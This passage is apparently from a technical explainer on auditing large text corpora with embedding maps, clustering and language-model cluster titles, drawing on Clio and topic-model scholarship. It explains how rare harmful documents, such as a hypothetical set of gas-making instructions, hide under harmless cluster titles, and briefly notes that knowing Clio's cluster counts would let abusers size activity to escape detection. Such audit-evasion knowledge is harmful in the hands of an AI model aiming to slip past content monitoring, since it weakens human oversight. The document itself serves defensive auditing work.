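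Points in the middle have this effect in high dimensions because, if many documents are all about equally far apart, their average is closer to each of them than they are to one another. A point placed there becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every document and takes affinity away from the real neighbours. With 400 points from two clear groups in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point destroyed the two clusters on the t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues constructed these points artificially. Long documents on many subjects might have a similar effect in a real corpus, particularly if the auditor averages the embeddings of their chunks, but how often this happens is an open question.

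The evidence for UMAP is also only experimental. Like t-SNE, UMAP hid far outliers, but it tended to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE usually left them at the edge. A single middle point did less damage than with t-SNE, but several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably.

### Why no flat map can keep every neighbourhood

A better algorithm would not remove all of these errors. Suppose a general article about hobbies has six neighbours, one each on beekeeping, chess, pottery, cycling, knitting and baking, and no two of the six are neighbours of each other. On a flat map, at most five dots can lie within a given distance of a central dot while staying more than that distance from one another. The map will therefore show either one of the six too far from the article or two unrelated documents too close together.

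Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied this problem in general. They treat a corpus as a graph, with a link between any two documents that are neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is some distance r such that all linked documents lie closer than r and all unlinked documents lie at least α × r apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link from the map. A smaller α lets some strangers sit closer than some neighbours. For all but a tiny fraction of the possible graphs on n documents, the number of dimensions must be at least

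(log n − 2 log 2) ÷ (2 log(8 ÷ α))

so it grows with the logarithm of the size of the corpus. Recovering every link in ordinary Euclidean space is much harder. Snoeck and colleagues cite a result from 1989 that nearly all graphs then require at least n ÷ 15 dimensions, or 67 for a thousand documents.

"Nearly all graphs" is a strong assumption. In a typical graph of this kind, each document has links to about half of the others, while UMAP's neighbour lists contain only 15. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also considered graphs in which every document has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows, though slightly more slowly. With a million documents, sixteen neighbours each and α = 1, their formula gives a minimum of about 2.5. A flat map counts as 3 by their measure of dimension, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful map at that size. For a corpus of 3.87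 billion documents, like that of Olmo 3, the minimum rises to about 3.9, which does rule one out.

These graphs are also random, whereas documents in a real corpus cluster by subject. But Snoeck and colleagues tested a model with built-in clusters and found that the required dimension still typically grows with the logarithm of n, even when the clusters are prominent. Some regular structures, such as chains and fully linked groups, fit into a few dimensions. A map counts as a failure if it misplaces even one pair, so the results show that large maps will contain errors, but not whether these affect one neighbour in a hundred or one in two.

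### The case for using the maps anyway

Bergam and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs, by Arora and colleagues (2018) and by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019), that t-SNE will show clusters in the data if they are sufficiently compact and well separated. Clusters in a t-SNE map don't prove that the data contain such clusters, as the impostors demonstrate. Real data may also fail to meet the proofs' conditions. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, did not properly show the known clusters in real datasets that lacked the required separation.

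The insensitivity to added constants is also useful. Independent noise in each number of an embedding adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that amount, so it can still find the groups. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the t-SNE map hardly changed even as the distances became nearly equal. Methods that try to reproduce the distances themselves can't do this, which is why one of them, multidimensional scaling, gave a shapeless picture of the Wikipedia paragraphs. If the common part of the distances is noise, ignoring it lets t-SNE recover clusters that the noise had hidden, but if it reflects a real fact about the documents, ignoring it exaggerates the clusters. Discarding the common part is therefore reasonable for finding groups but not for judging how different they are.

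De Bodt and colleagues give the fullest defence of these maps. The 21 co-authors include a creator of UMAP, so they aren't neutral, but they concede most of the criticisms. They compare maps to microscopes and telescopes, which help people notice things nobody had thought to look for. In their own research, they used maps to find clusters of retracted papers among biomedical abstracts, as well as duplicated samples and incorrect labels. They also point out that clustering is criticised less than mapping, although it forces each item into a category and may distort the data even more.

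Under their strict conditions, a flat map shouldn't be used to support a definitive statement about the data, and any hypothesis it suggests needs an independent test. People also shouldn't run further computations, including clustering, on the map coordinates. Neither Bergam and colleagues' theorems nor the impossibility results conflict with this position. The disagreement is mainly about whether people who look at maps will follow these conditions.

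### How researchers misread maps

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers compared clusters on the projection in 46 of the papers and gave a meaning to regions or axes in 34. Not all of these readings are mistakes, because most of the papers used PCA, whose axes and distances have a definite meaning. But Cashman and colleagues also found researchers who interpreted the distances between clusters in projections that don't preserve them, drew labelled axes and grid lines on t-SNE and UMAP plots, or ran statistical tests on the projected data. They describe misinterpretation as common but don't give an overall rate.

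Researchers most often used the plots to confirm groups they already expected. When the groups separated on the plot, the researchers took this as evidence that their measurements could distinguish them. Cashman and colleagues recommend training a classifier on the full data for that purpose, since it can use the information that a projection discards. They also mention den-SNE and densMAP, versions of t-SNE and UMAP that keep some information about density. None of the 71 papers used interactive analysis, but auditors with an interactive map can open the documents behind a suspicious cluster.

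Flattening data to two dimensions can make groups look more separate than they are. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) recounts the criticism of a UMAP plot published by a large US project that aims to sequence a million genomes. The plot showed genetic data coloured by volunteers' self-reported race, and it seemed to contain well-defined groups. Critics objected that it falsely implied that race is biologically determined. De Bodt and colleagues describe how such a picture can arise. A child whose parents come from different continents may be placed inside one cluster instead of between the two, which leaves the gap between them empty. In the same way, an article about both beekeeping and chemistry may be placed among the beekeeping posts, leading a reader to conclude wrongly that the two subjects don't overlap.

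### What to trust on a map

The features of a t-SNE or UMAP map differ greatly in reliability. From most to least trustworthy, they are roughly as follows.

1. Near neighbours. Two dots that almost touch usually represent documents with similar embeddings. Of the six methods that de Bodt and colleagues compared, t-SNE was best at preserving each point's ten nearest neighbours. The main exceptions are outliers, which have to go somewhere. A nearest-neighbour search in the full embeddings will expose them. PTOLEMY, a tool from Wootton, Bromley and Setlur (2026), in *PTOLEMY*, follows this principle: it shows analysts a flat map of their past work for orientation, but computes similarity from the full embeddings.

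2. The existence of a cluster. A large, distinct clump probably reflects a real group in the lists of neighbours, but it may be one part of a continuous range that the method has broken up. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* also warns that clusters can change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the map is very stable even though it fits noise.

3. The sharpness of a cluster. A wide gap around a clump is compatible with strong separation in the embeddings and with almost none.

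4. The arrangement of clusters. If "Beekeeping" is next to "Pest control", the two may well be related, but the distance between them can't be compared with other distances on the map. Left, right, up and down have no meaning at all.

5. Area and dot density. These reflect the fitted scales and the balance of attraction and repulsion at least as much as the number of documents.

6. Lone dots. A dot on its own is worth opening, but the strangest documents in the corpus are probably somewhere else, at the edge of a cluster or inside it.

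7. Empty space. The methods push dots apart and pull neighbours together, which leaves blank areas even when the documents themselves vary continuously. A blank area doesn't correspond to any particular subject, so it is not evidence that the corpus lacks one.

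## How clusters are drawn and labelled

An auditor who browses a large map relies mainly on cluster titles, which a program writes using only a small part of each cluster. The auditor can miss a harmful document because of how an algorithm groups the documents or how the program names the group.

### k-means

In k-means, the user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm does the following:

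1. Pick k starting positions among the embeddings, called centres.
2. Assign each document to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the documents assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each round of k-means lowers the total squared distance between documents and their centres, though different starting centres can lead to different results. Every document gets a cluster, so even a page of random characters joins the nearest centre, and among 10,000 other documents it barely moves that centre. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) rejects k-means partly because it forces documents into clusters that don't suit them.

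In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used k-means in a system of the same name that analyses conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations vary continuously and don't fall into separate groups. When the data has no gaps, k-means still divides it into neighbourhoods that a person can read one at a time.

### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

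Density-based methods group documents in crowded regions and leave out those in between. In DBSCAN, the user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A document with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core document. Core documents within the radius of each other join the same cluster, so a chain of them can form a cluster of any shape. Other documents join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core documents, and the rest are noise. The user doesn't set the number of clusters, but a single radius rarely suits both a tight clump of near-identical advertisements and a loose group of essays.

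HDBSCAN avoids this problem by considering every radius at once. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) sets out the steps. The core distance cᵢ of a document is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded regions. The algorithm then replaces ordinary distances with

mutual reachability distance = max(cᵢ, cⱼ, distance between i and j)

Suppose two posts about mites are 0.1 apart and each has a core distance of 0.2. Their mutual reachability distance is 0.2. If an isolated document is 0.6 from the nearer post and has a core distance of 0.7, its mutual reachability distance from that post is 0.7. The formula therefore pushes isolated documents further away and leaves crowded regions mostly unchanged.

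Next, the algorithm joins all the documents with the set of links that has the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree) and removes the links one by one, longest first. If a removal leaves two pieces that each meet a minimum cluster size set by the user, each becomes a new cluster. If one piece is smaller than the minimum, its documents drop out of the cluster. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of distances and labels documents outside all of them as noise.

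### How large the noise group gets

The noise group is often large. Most of the figures below come from BERTopic, a popular open-source tool that embeds documents, reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and labels the clusters with distinctive words. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that BERTopic left out 18.8% of documents on average across its benchmarks, and 27.8% on a collection of news articles. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), which studies a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025) reports that about 73% of tweets were left out, the lowest share the researchers found while tuning the settings.

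Much of this noise is probably harmless, since many short posts have no clear subject, but rare material ends up there too. If the minimum cluster size is 100, then 60 documents with instructions for a poisonous gas can't form a cluster, however similar they are. Some pipelines add a further filter. The one in *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) dissolves any topic of fewer than 100 patents that is unlike every other topic, and returns its patents to the noise group. That is reasonable for an overview of patents, but in an audit it would remove the small, unusual groups that matter most.

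*TriTopic* similarly objects that leaving out difficult documents makes the remaining clusters look purer and may discard critical information. Its own method assigns every document to a cluster and still agrees better with known categories than BERTopic does (0.575 against 0.510, where 1 is perfect agreement).

BERTopic users can also move each noise document to the nearest topic. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reassigned all of its noise this way, so about half of the posts in its topics were ones that HDBSCAN had left out. This makes the map tidier, but it puts documents that fit no topic well under labels that don't describe them, and it inflates each topic's document count. An auditor should instead keep the noise as a separate group, read a random sample of it, and cluster it again with a smaller minimum cluster size.

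### Before or after the projection

Like Nomic Atlas, Clio clusters the full embeddings and uses the flat map only for display. Embedding Atlas instead clusters the dots on the map by density, using a method from *A Scalable Approach to Clustering Embedding Projections* (Ren, Hohman and Moritz, 2025). The method divides the map into a grid of, say, 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. From each pixel it moves repeatedly to the densest neighbouring pixel until it reaches a peak, and pixels that lead to the same peak form a region. It then merges regions whose peaks are close to a shared boundary, and removes any part of a region where the density is less than a tenth of the region's highest density.

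Ren and colleagues' method of drawing clusters on the map takes about 55 milliseconds regardless of the number of documents, while HDBSCAN took 12 seconds on 63,000. They argue that clusters from the full embeddings can overlap on the map, which confuses readers, while clusters drawn on the map match the groups people see. They concede that clustering this way "does not faithfully represent clusters in the original high-dimensional data".

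Errors in the projection therefore carry over into the titles. If UMAP breaks a continuous range of documents into three clumps, the auditor gets three clusters with three titles. If it puts a distant outlier inside "Beekeeping", the outlier is labelled as a beekeeping document. k-means on the full embeddings would also assign the outlier to a cluster, but sorting that cluster by distance from its centre would expose it. The grid method also relies on dot density, which the projection alters.

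*DRtool* (2025) compares the two approaches on 1,500 images of handwritten digits. Of the ten k-means clusters from the full data, two formed a single clump on the UMAP map, one was split into two clumps, and one was mixed with points from other clusters. An auditor could therefore get a different list of clusters from each approach, and the comparison doesn't show which grouping was right.

Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to trace such disagreements. Using the neighbour links that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any dots, they calculate what share of each document's total link weight goes to documents with the same label. If the share is high but the group is scattered on the map, the placement is at fault. If the share is low, no placement that relies on those links can recover the group. An auditor could use cluster names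 as the labels to test whether a cluster drawn on the map has any basis in the links.

Clustering the full embeddings is also difficult, because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, which makes dense regions harder to find. As a compromise, BERTopic reduces the embeddings to five dimensions by default, rather than two. In *Unveiling 3D Ocean Biogeochemical Provinces in the North Atlantic* (2025), every clustering method performed better after UMAP had reduced six ocean measurements to three dimensions. That result may not apply to text, which is very different from ocean data. UMAP also tends to make data look more clustered, so better scores after a reduction don't prove that the clusters are better.

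### Clustering first, or without embeddings

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, cluster the full data before drawing it, which reverses the usual order. They make a separate flat picture of each cluster, then arrange the pictures by sliding, rotating or flipping them, without changing the distances inside them. A single setting, α, multiplies the distances between clusters to reduce overlap. In a test with ten equally distant clusters, the flat arrangement had room for only about four without overlap, but setting α to 2 removed almost all the overlap.

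This shows which distances the user has stretched, and the titles no longer depend on the layout. Mistakes in the initial clustering remain, however. Coda and colleagues also suggest that users may discard noise documents before drawing the picture, which an auditor should not do.

In *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) form clusters without embeddings. A language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each document, proposes topics from the most frequent keywords, and then assigns each summary to a topic. Rare subjects can still disappear, because their keywords may not be frequent enough to be included. But the software puts documents that fit no topic into a leftover group and divides that group in the same way, which could reveal topics missed the first time.

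### How a cluster gets its title

The simplest titles are lists of distinctive words. Ren and colleagues use a common formula called c-TF-IDF, a standard version of which is

weight of a word = count in the cluster × log(1 + A ÷ count in all clusters)

where A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 100,000. If "the" occurs 6,000 times in a cluster and 6 million times overall, its weight is about 99. If "mite" occurs 500 times in the cluster and 600 times overall, its weight is about 2,560, so "mite" goes into the title and "the" doesn't. A word from a small minority of the cluster's documents usually has too low a count to appear.

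Most newer systems label clusters with a language model and differ mainly in what they show it. Clio gives the model 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the title distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* supplies the keywords and one representative excerpt. *KletterMix* (2026), which describes German pretraining data, uses the 100 texts in each cluster with the best translation-quality scores. Badly translated or corrupted pages are therefore unlikely to influence the title, even if the cluster contains many of them. However, the KletterMix prompt requires a title starting with "Mixed:" if the examples have no single subject.

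### A harmless title for a mixed cluster

In a hypothetical cluster of 2,000 documents, 1,940 are about keeping pests out of homes and gardens, and 60 explain how to make a poisonous gas. Both groups use words about chemicals, fumes and sealed rooms. The labelling program picks ten documents at random, all about ants, moths or slugs, and the model labels the cluster "Home and garden pest control". An auditor looking for dangerous chemistry reads the label and skips the cluster.

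A random sample of ten will contain none of the 60 documents 74% of the time. A sample of 50 will contain none of them only 21% of the time, but it will contain at most two about four times out of five. Even with one or two of them in the sample, the title would probably stay the same, because in a prompt like Clio's the model is told to choose a name that reflects most of the items "rather than reflecting only one or two".

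*Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) calls this problem "minority-topic overshadowing". In its example, two questions about booking train tickets and one about cancelling a ticket get the summary "Questions about booking train tickets." Scholars who used topic models, an older way of finding themes in text, had similar trouble with labels.

Choosing the documents differently helps somewhat. *TopicMerge* (2026) selects documents that are as far from each other as possible, for example 32 per cluster, because documents near the centre over-represent the main theme. This would probably catch the gas instructions if their embeddings were at the edge of the cluster, but not if they were in the middle of the pest-control documents. *TopicMerge* also still prompts for the common themes. For an audit, it would be better to prompt separately for the main subject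 and for anything in the sample that doesn't fit it.

A larger sample may not be enough either. In *LangLasso*, Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini describe clusters of penguins from tables of measurements. For a cluster that contained several species, the model mentioned variability but never identified the mixture, whether it received summary statistics, a fifth of the data or all of it. Sampling therefore can't explain the failure, though this is only indirect evidence because tables of measurements are not text.

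### How accurate the titles are

In the best-known test, from 2024, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 20 known categories. Clio grouped the conversations into clusters, named the clusters, and matched each one to a category. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, with 18 categories of harmful or unethical requests, the figure was 84%. The team attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the generated conversations.

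The team also checked 183 clusters by hand. The titles were accurate for 99% of clusters from ordinary conversations and 96% of clusters from conversations that safety software had flagged. Most errors in the flagged group were titles that described the harm too generically. These are good results for an overview of a dataset, but they don't show that titles reveal rare material. The synthetic categories held about 1,000 conversations each, so they didn't test for it. In the manual check, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The gas instructions made up the same share of the pest-control cluster, and an accurate title could still leave them out.

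Synthetic tests may also be too easy. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) asked language models to group errors in generated text, and compared the groups with those of human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, GPT-4o and Gemini scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on synthetic data, but only 0.13 to 0.17 on real data. The descriptions of the groups also matched much less well on real data. The task differs from Clio's, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any accuracy figure based only on synthetic text.

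Later tests on real text give very different figures, depending on the task. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), two experts judged the assigned theme an adequate match for about 90% of the Bluesky posts. Clusters whose summaries didn't fit their own texts had already been flagged as incoherent, which may have raised that figure. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) used a harder test, in which a language model given descriptions of 64 clusters matched new texts to the right one 56% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. Some of the errors may reflect overlapping clusters rather than bad descriptions, but an auditor who picks clusters by title faces much the same task.

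Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), two annotators matched labels to 50 clusters of botany papers and agreed on only 38.

Cohen and colleagues propose two checks that an auditor could run on any map. To test the grouping, a judge sees several documents from one cluster and one from another, and tries to find the odd one out. To test the label, the judge sees several documents from one cluster and tries to pick its description from a list. Both checks are easy to run, but like the labelling step, they use a small sample that can miss rare documents. Five random documents from the pest-control cluster would include a gas recipe only about 14% of the time. In *ProxAnn* (2025), people or a language model infer a cluster's category from some of its documents and then rate how well others fit. An auditor could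 adapt this by rating documents from the edge of the cluster, where misfits are more likely.

### Few large clusters or many small ones

The number of clusters largely determines whether a small group gets its own title. The table assumes that the 60 gas documents belong to a corpus of 2 million and stay together in one cluster of average size, and that an auditor needs five seconds per title.

| Number of clusters | Average size | Gas documents as share of their cluster | Expected number in a sample of 50 | Time to read all titles |
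|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.3 | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 3% | 1.5 | 1.4 hours |
| 20,000 | 100 | 60% | 30 | 28 hours |

With 200 clusters, the group of 60 documents is too small a share of its cluster to show up in the title, but with 20,000 it is the majority and will probably determine the title. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that labelling 1,000 clusters would cost $3.75 at 2024 prices, which comes to about $75 for 20,000. The main constraint is the auditor's time. Even with smaller clusters, the group may be missed, because k-means may divide the documents among several clusters, or the embedding model may already have placed them far apart according to their source.

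Cluster size matters even more when a developer deletes whole clusters, as MiniPile's developer did to draw a small corpus from the Pile. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025), a study of short Twitter biographies, found that the reliability of model-written cluster names depended more on the number of clusters than on the choice of dataset.

HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size sets how fine-grained the clusters are. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied BERTopic to about 270,900 Reddit documents with a minimum of 541, or 0.2% of the collection. The runs requested 10 to 15 topics, but in five of the six, HDBSCAN found the same six clusters. Requesting a number of topics could merge clusters but not create new ones. In the Olmo 3 corpus, a minimum of 0.2% would be about 7.7 million documents, so the method would miss any smaller group.

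Clio groups thousands of small clusters under a few dozen broad titles, so an auditor can read less by opening only the branches that look relevant. But a broad title can fail to describe a small cluster under it, just as a small cluster's title can fail to describe a document in it. In one test, Clio placed many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Its prompts for the upper levels include a slight preference for titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which should help. A safer approach is to search the lowest-level titles directly, or have a language model screen all of them.

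Tamkin and colleagues don't disclose the values of k that Clio uses. Anyone who knew them could work out how much coordinated abuse would fit inside a larger cluster without forming its own cluster.

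## What distant reading learned about misreading large text collections

Historians and literary scholars explored large collections with topic models years before embedding maps became common. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. These scholars ran into many of the problems that auditors now have with clusters, and they tested each other's results in public, sometimes angrily.

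The usual topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). The user chooses the number of topics, and the software assigns every word in every document to a topic at random. It then goes through the words many times and reassigns each one. In a common version, leaving out some small constants, the chance that a word goes to a given topic is proportional to

number of the document's other words in the topic × the word's share of the topic

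Suppose 30 of a document's other words are in a topic about rivers and 2 are in a topic about finance. The word "bank" makes up 1% of the river topic and 4% of the finance topic. Multiplying gives scores of 30 × 0.01 = 0.30 for rivers and 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for finance, so "bank" has a 79% chance of going to the river topic. After many rounds of reassigning words, those that often occur in the same documents mostly share a topic. The user then names each topic, usually after reading its ten or so most frequent words.

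### Ships' logs as texts

In *Words Alone* (2013), the historian Benjamin Schmidt, who later co-wrote the *Atlas Whitepaper* on Nomic Atlas, argued that scholars too easily trusted the topics that topic models produce. He said most uses of these models assume that a topic is coherent (its words belong together) and stable (it means the same thing in different kinds of documents). Both assumptions are hard to check in ordinary text, because a topic consists of thousands of words and people look at only the first few.

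Schmidt therefore ran LDA on data he could see all at once: American ships' logbooks that the naval officer Matthew Maury had collected in the nineteenth century. Each voyage became a text, and each day's position, to a tenth of a degree, became a word, so a ship that spent two days in Boston produced the same word twice. This gave about 11,000 texts and 600,000 words. LDA had no information about where the positions were, only about which ones occurred in the same voyages. Schmidt could then plot every position in a topic on a world map and see whether the topic made sense.

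With 25 topics, the results were better than he thought they should have been. Six of the topics roughly matched major whaling grounds, so someone who knew the history could have used them to pick out the whaling voyages. But k-means also separated the kinds of voyage very well, and the best method used metadata to compare each voyage with voyages from known whaling ports such as New Bedford.

With nine topics, LDA put whaling from Hawaii in the same topic as unrelated shipping between the east coast of the United States and England. The mistake was obvious on the map but not in the topic's ten most common positions. Seven were on the transatlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, so from those positions alone Schmidt would probably have called the topic "transatlantic shipping". If he had noticed the whalers without a map, he might have invented a reason for the connection. He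 warned that such stories are easy to tell because "everything is connected, somehow".

The top ten positions were misleading even for coherent topics. One topic stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro, but its most common positions suggested the Gulf of Mexico. Another covered voyages home from Calcutta and Bombay, but almost all of its top positions were in the Strait of Malacca. The places where ships spent the most days came first in the list, while the shape of the route depended on thousands of positions that each occurred rarely.

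This was an extreme test, since Schmidt applied default settings designed for text to voyages, and he expected LDA to do better on language. The experiment can't show how often topics are mixed, but it shows that a list of top words can look coherent when the topic is not. An auditor makes the same mistake by assuming that every document in a cluster titled "Home and garden pest control" is about pest control.

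An embedding map is also a worse check on clusters than Schmidt's map was on topics. The coastlines and whaling grounds existed independently of his model, so a bad topic looked wrong on the map. Positions on an embedding map come from the same embeddings as the clusters, so a mixed cluster can appear as one compact patch. An auditor needs information from outside the embeddings, such as web addresses or the text itself, to see that the cluster is mixed.

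### Topics that change over time

Scholars often chart how much of a collection each topic makes up, year by year. LDA treats a topic's vocabulary as fixed, although spelling, usage and subject matter change over the decades. To see what such charts might hide, Schmidt fit a 125-topic model to the 3,500 longest articles in *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association. He then split the words in each topic into an earlier and a later half and ranked the words in each half separately.

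One topic seemed to concern land-grant universities before 1959 and Mark Twain afterward. Its top words overall were "grant", "state", "twain", "language", "foreign", "bs" and "teachers", which might suggest American education. Before 1959, "bs" and "ba", presumably the degrees, were its third and fourth most common words. After 1959 they fell to 115th and 570th, and the leading words were "twain", "language", "mark" and "clemens" (Twain's real name was Samuel Clemens). A chart of the topic's frequency would have shown both subjects as one continuous line.

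Schmidt chose this example as one of the worst, but he found it far from unique among the 70 or so topics in English. Some topics shifted even in a random dozen. One was about Italian subjects throughout, but it relied heavily on the British Museum before 1924 and on Dante and Petrarch afterwards.

An auditor would make a similar mistake by assuming that a cluster's content hasn't changed because its share of web pages stayed steady for ten years. A cluster about phone masts could stay the same size while calls for arson replaced planning notices. If the documents are dated, the auditor can split each cluster into an earlier and a later half, then compare their distinctive words or read a few random documents from each. Clusters can also be split by website or language and checked the same way.

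Schmidt also preferred plain word counts as public evidence, because more people can find the errors in them. In an example like his, someone charts the word "Istanbul", sees it become common around 1930, and credits Atatürk's policies with making an obscure town famous. A reader who knows Turkish history could point out that the city already existed under another name. Far fewer readers could find a similar error in a topic model, and the same is probably true of an embedding map.

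### Eyeballing

In *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, Gillings and Hardie (2022) call the usual way of naming topics "eyeballing", meaning a quick and largely unsystematic look at the top words. They built two topic models of the same corpus, one with stopwords (very common words such as "the") and one without, and labelled the topics by eyeballing and, separately, by closely reading a sample of the texts.

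Gillings and Hardie found that labeling topics by eyeballing produced incomplete or incorrect labels, while close reading produced more detailed and accurate ones. The labels also depended considerably on the analysts' specialist knowledge, and removing stopwords changed the outcome drastically. They concluded that a topic model is unlikely to capture differences of perspective. Embeddings have a similar weakness with stance.

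An auditor who accepts a cluster's title without reading any of its documents is also eyeballing. Titles that a language model writes from excerpts are at least based on sentences rather than isolated words, but someone still has to check them against documents the model did not use.

### Do topic models model topics?

Shadrova, in *Topic models do not model topics*, objects to topic modeling itself. Her basic argument is that a program cannot extract a topic, in the ordinary sense, from a text. Her example is a sentence about a king who dies and a queen who dies after him. A linguist might say its topic is first the king and then the queen. A literary scholar might find the theme of grief, and a social scientist might file it under royalty. Each constructs a category for a purpose, using knowledge that the words don't contain.

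She also argues that the models are incomplete. A popular software package uses only the 10,000 most frequent words. In a corpus of 3,312 decisions by Germany's constitutional court, this leaves out 48,000 words, or 82.8% of the vocabulary. Rare words can change an interpretation. For example, a list with "table", "bar" and "box" seems to be about furniture, but adding "graph" suggests it is about charts.

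Topic models are also unstable. Shadrova cites a study of the same court in which adding 10 texts to a corpus of more than 3,000 caused massive changes in the topics. Researchers can't check every alternative either, because five possible numbers of topics and 10,000 possible starting words would give 50,000 models. Comparing just 50 with each other would take 1,225 comparisons and leave 99.9% of the models unexamined.

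Her point about prevalence is the most useful for auditors. People name a topic based on its top ten words or fewer, but the software measures its prevalence using all its words. Suppose a topic accounts for 5% of the words in a corpus, and its top ten words make up a fifth of that. The label is then based on words that make up 1% of the corpus, and nobody looked at the words that make up the other 4%. An auditor makes this mistake by reporting that 5% of a corpus is about pest control because a cluster with that title holds 5% of the documents.

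Some of the other objections are weaker. The figure of 50,000 is only illustrative, since LDA normally starts by assigning every word to a random topic, rather than starting from a single word. The number of possible models matters less than how much they differ, and Shadrova concedes that the overlap is hard to predict. The missing vocabulary is not a problem for embedding models, which break rare words into pieces instead of discarding them.

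Her basic argument also has less force when an auditor is looking for something specific. Scholars can reasonably disagree about the theme of a novel, but a competent reader can usually tell whether a document explains how to make a poisonous gas. The argument applies much more strongly to claims that a corpus is "mostly about" something.

### Two models of one journal

*What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us* (Goldstone and Underwood, 2012) gives a more favourable account. Andrew Goldstone and Ted Underwood each modelled *PMLA* independently, with different software and stopword lists. The two models they mainly discuss have 100 and 150 topics. One covers 1890 to 1999 and the other 1924 to 2006.

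Several trends appeared in both models. A topic about evidence and facts appeared mainly in the older articles, and topics about narrative, rhetoric and gender appeared mainly in the newer ones. Surprisingly, a topic led by the words "literary" and "literature" was fairly recent in both models and connected with debates about which works belong in the canon.

However, some topics had no counterpart in the other model. Underwood's model had a topic about structure, pattern and form, whose most prominent example was a letter to the editor about the structure of *Wuthering Heights*. Goldstone's model assigned 24% of the same letter to a topic about time, experience and reality, 13% to one about novels, and 12% to one about readers and interpretation. Someone using only Underwood's model might have written about a postwar fashion for structure, and someone using only Goldstone's about a fashion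 for discussing human experience.

Goldstone and Underwood compare the two models to jigsaw puzzles of the same picture, one cut into 100 pieces and the other into 150, with no pieces in common. They found that rerunning LDA with the same number of topics usually changed little, but changing the number could make the results look substantially different. They think different models may support different interpretations, but never ones that absolutely conflict.

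The comparison is fair for broad trends, but it assumes that every piece shows adjoining parts of the picture, which was not true of Schmidt's topic that joined Hawaii to the North Atlantic. Consistent results can also be inaccurate. Magsarjav (2025), in *Quantifying consistency and accuracy of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, reports that LDA found the right number of topics and that repeated runs gave similar topics, but that these were not the true ones. An auditor could similarly mistake agreement between two maps for confirmation when both use the same embeddings and therefore share their errors.

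Goldstone and Underwood also warn against interpreting one topic on its own. A topic of Italian words declined in *PMLA* after the middle of the century, but Italian itself may not have declined, because another Italian topic could have taken its place. Similarly, an auditor who judges a subject rare because its cluster of forum posts is small may have missed a second cluster of manuals on the same subject.

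They were also cautious about pictures. They drew their topics as a network, linking topics that tended to appear in the same articles, and found that small changes to the settings could give the same data a rather different shape. Topics far apart in the picture were not necessarily unrelated, because it left out weaker links. They treated the network as a convenience for browsing.

### Da's case against computational literary studies

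In *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*, Underwood (2020) points out that most critics of quantitative literary research have argued that numbers can't produce humanistic meaning. The literary scholar Nan Z. Da instead challenged the numbers themselves in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019). She reanalysed work from fourteen publications and argued that the statistical tools did not suit the texts and that the field's only robust findings were obvious ones.

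Critical Inquiry, which had published Da's essay, also hosted a debate, *Computational Literary Studies* (2019), in which several of the scholars she had criticised replied. Da had said that Underwood, in a study of detective fiction, should have compared older detective stories with other older fiction and newer ones with other newer fiction. He answered that he had done so, and she conceded the point. She also withdrew a sentence that misdescribed what a 5% significance level means.

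Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, was harsher. He accused Da of repeatedly misstating what other scholars had plainly written and what her own statistical analyses had done. For example, she had criticised Andrew Piper for not rescaling word frequencies before applying principal component analysis to Augustine's *Confessions*. Schmidt found that the textbook she cited leaves this choice to the researcher when all the variables have the same units.

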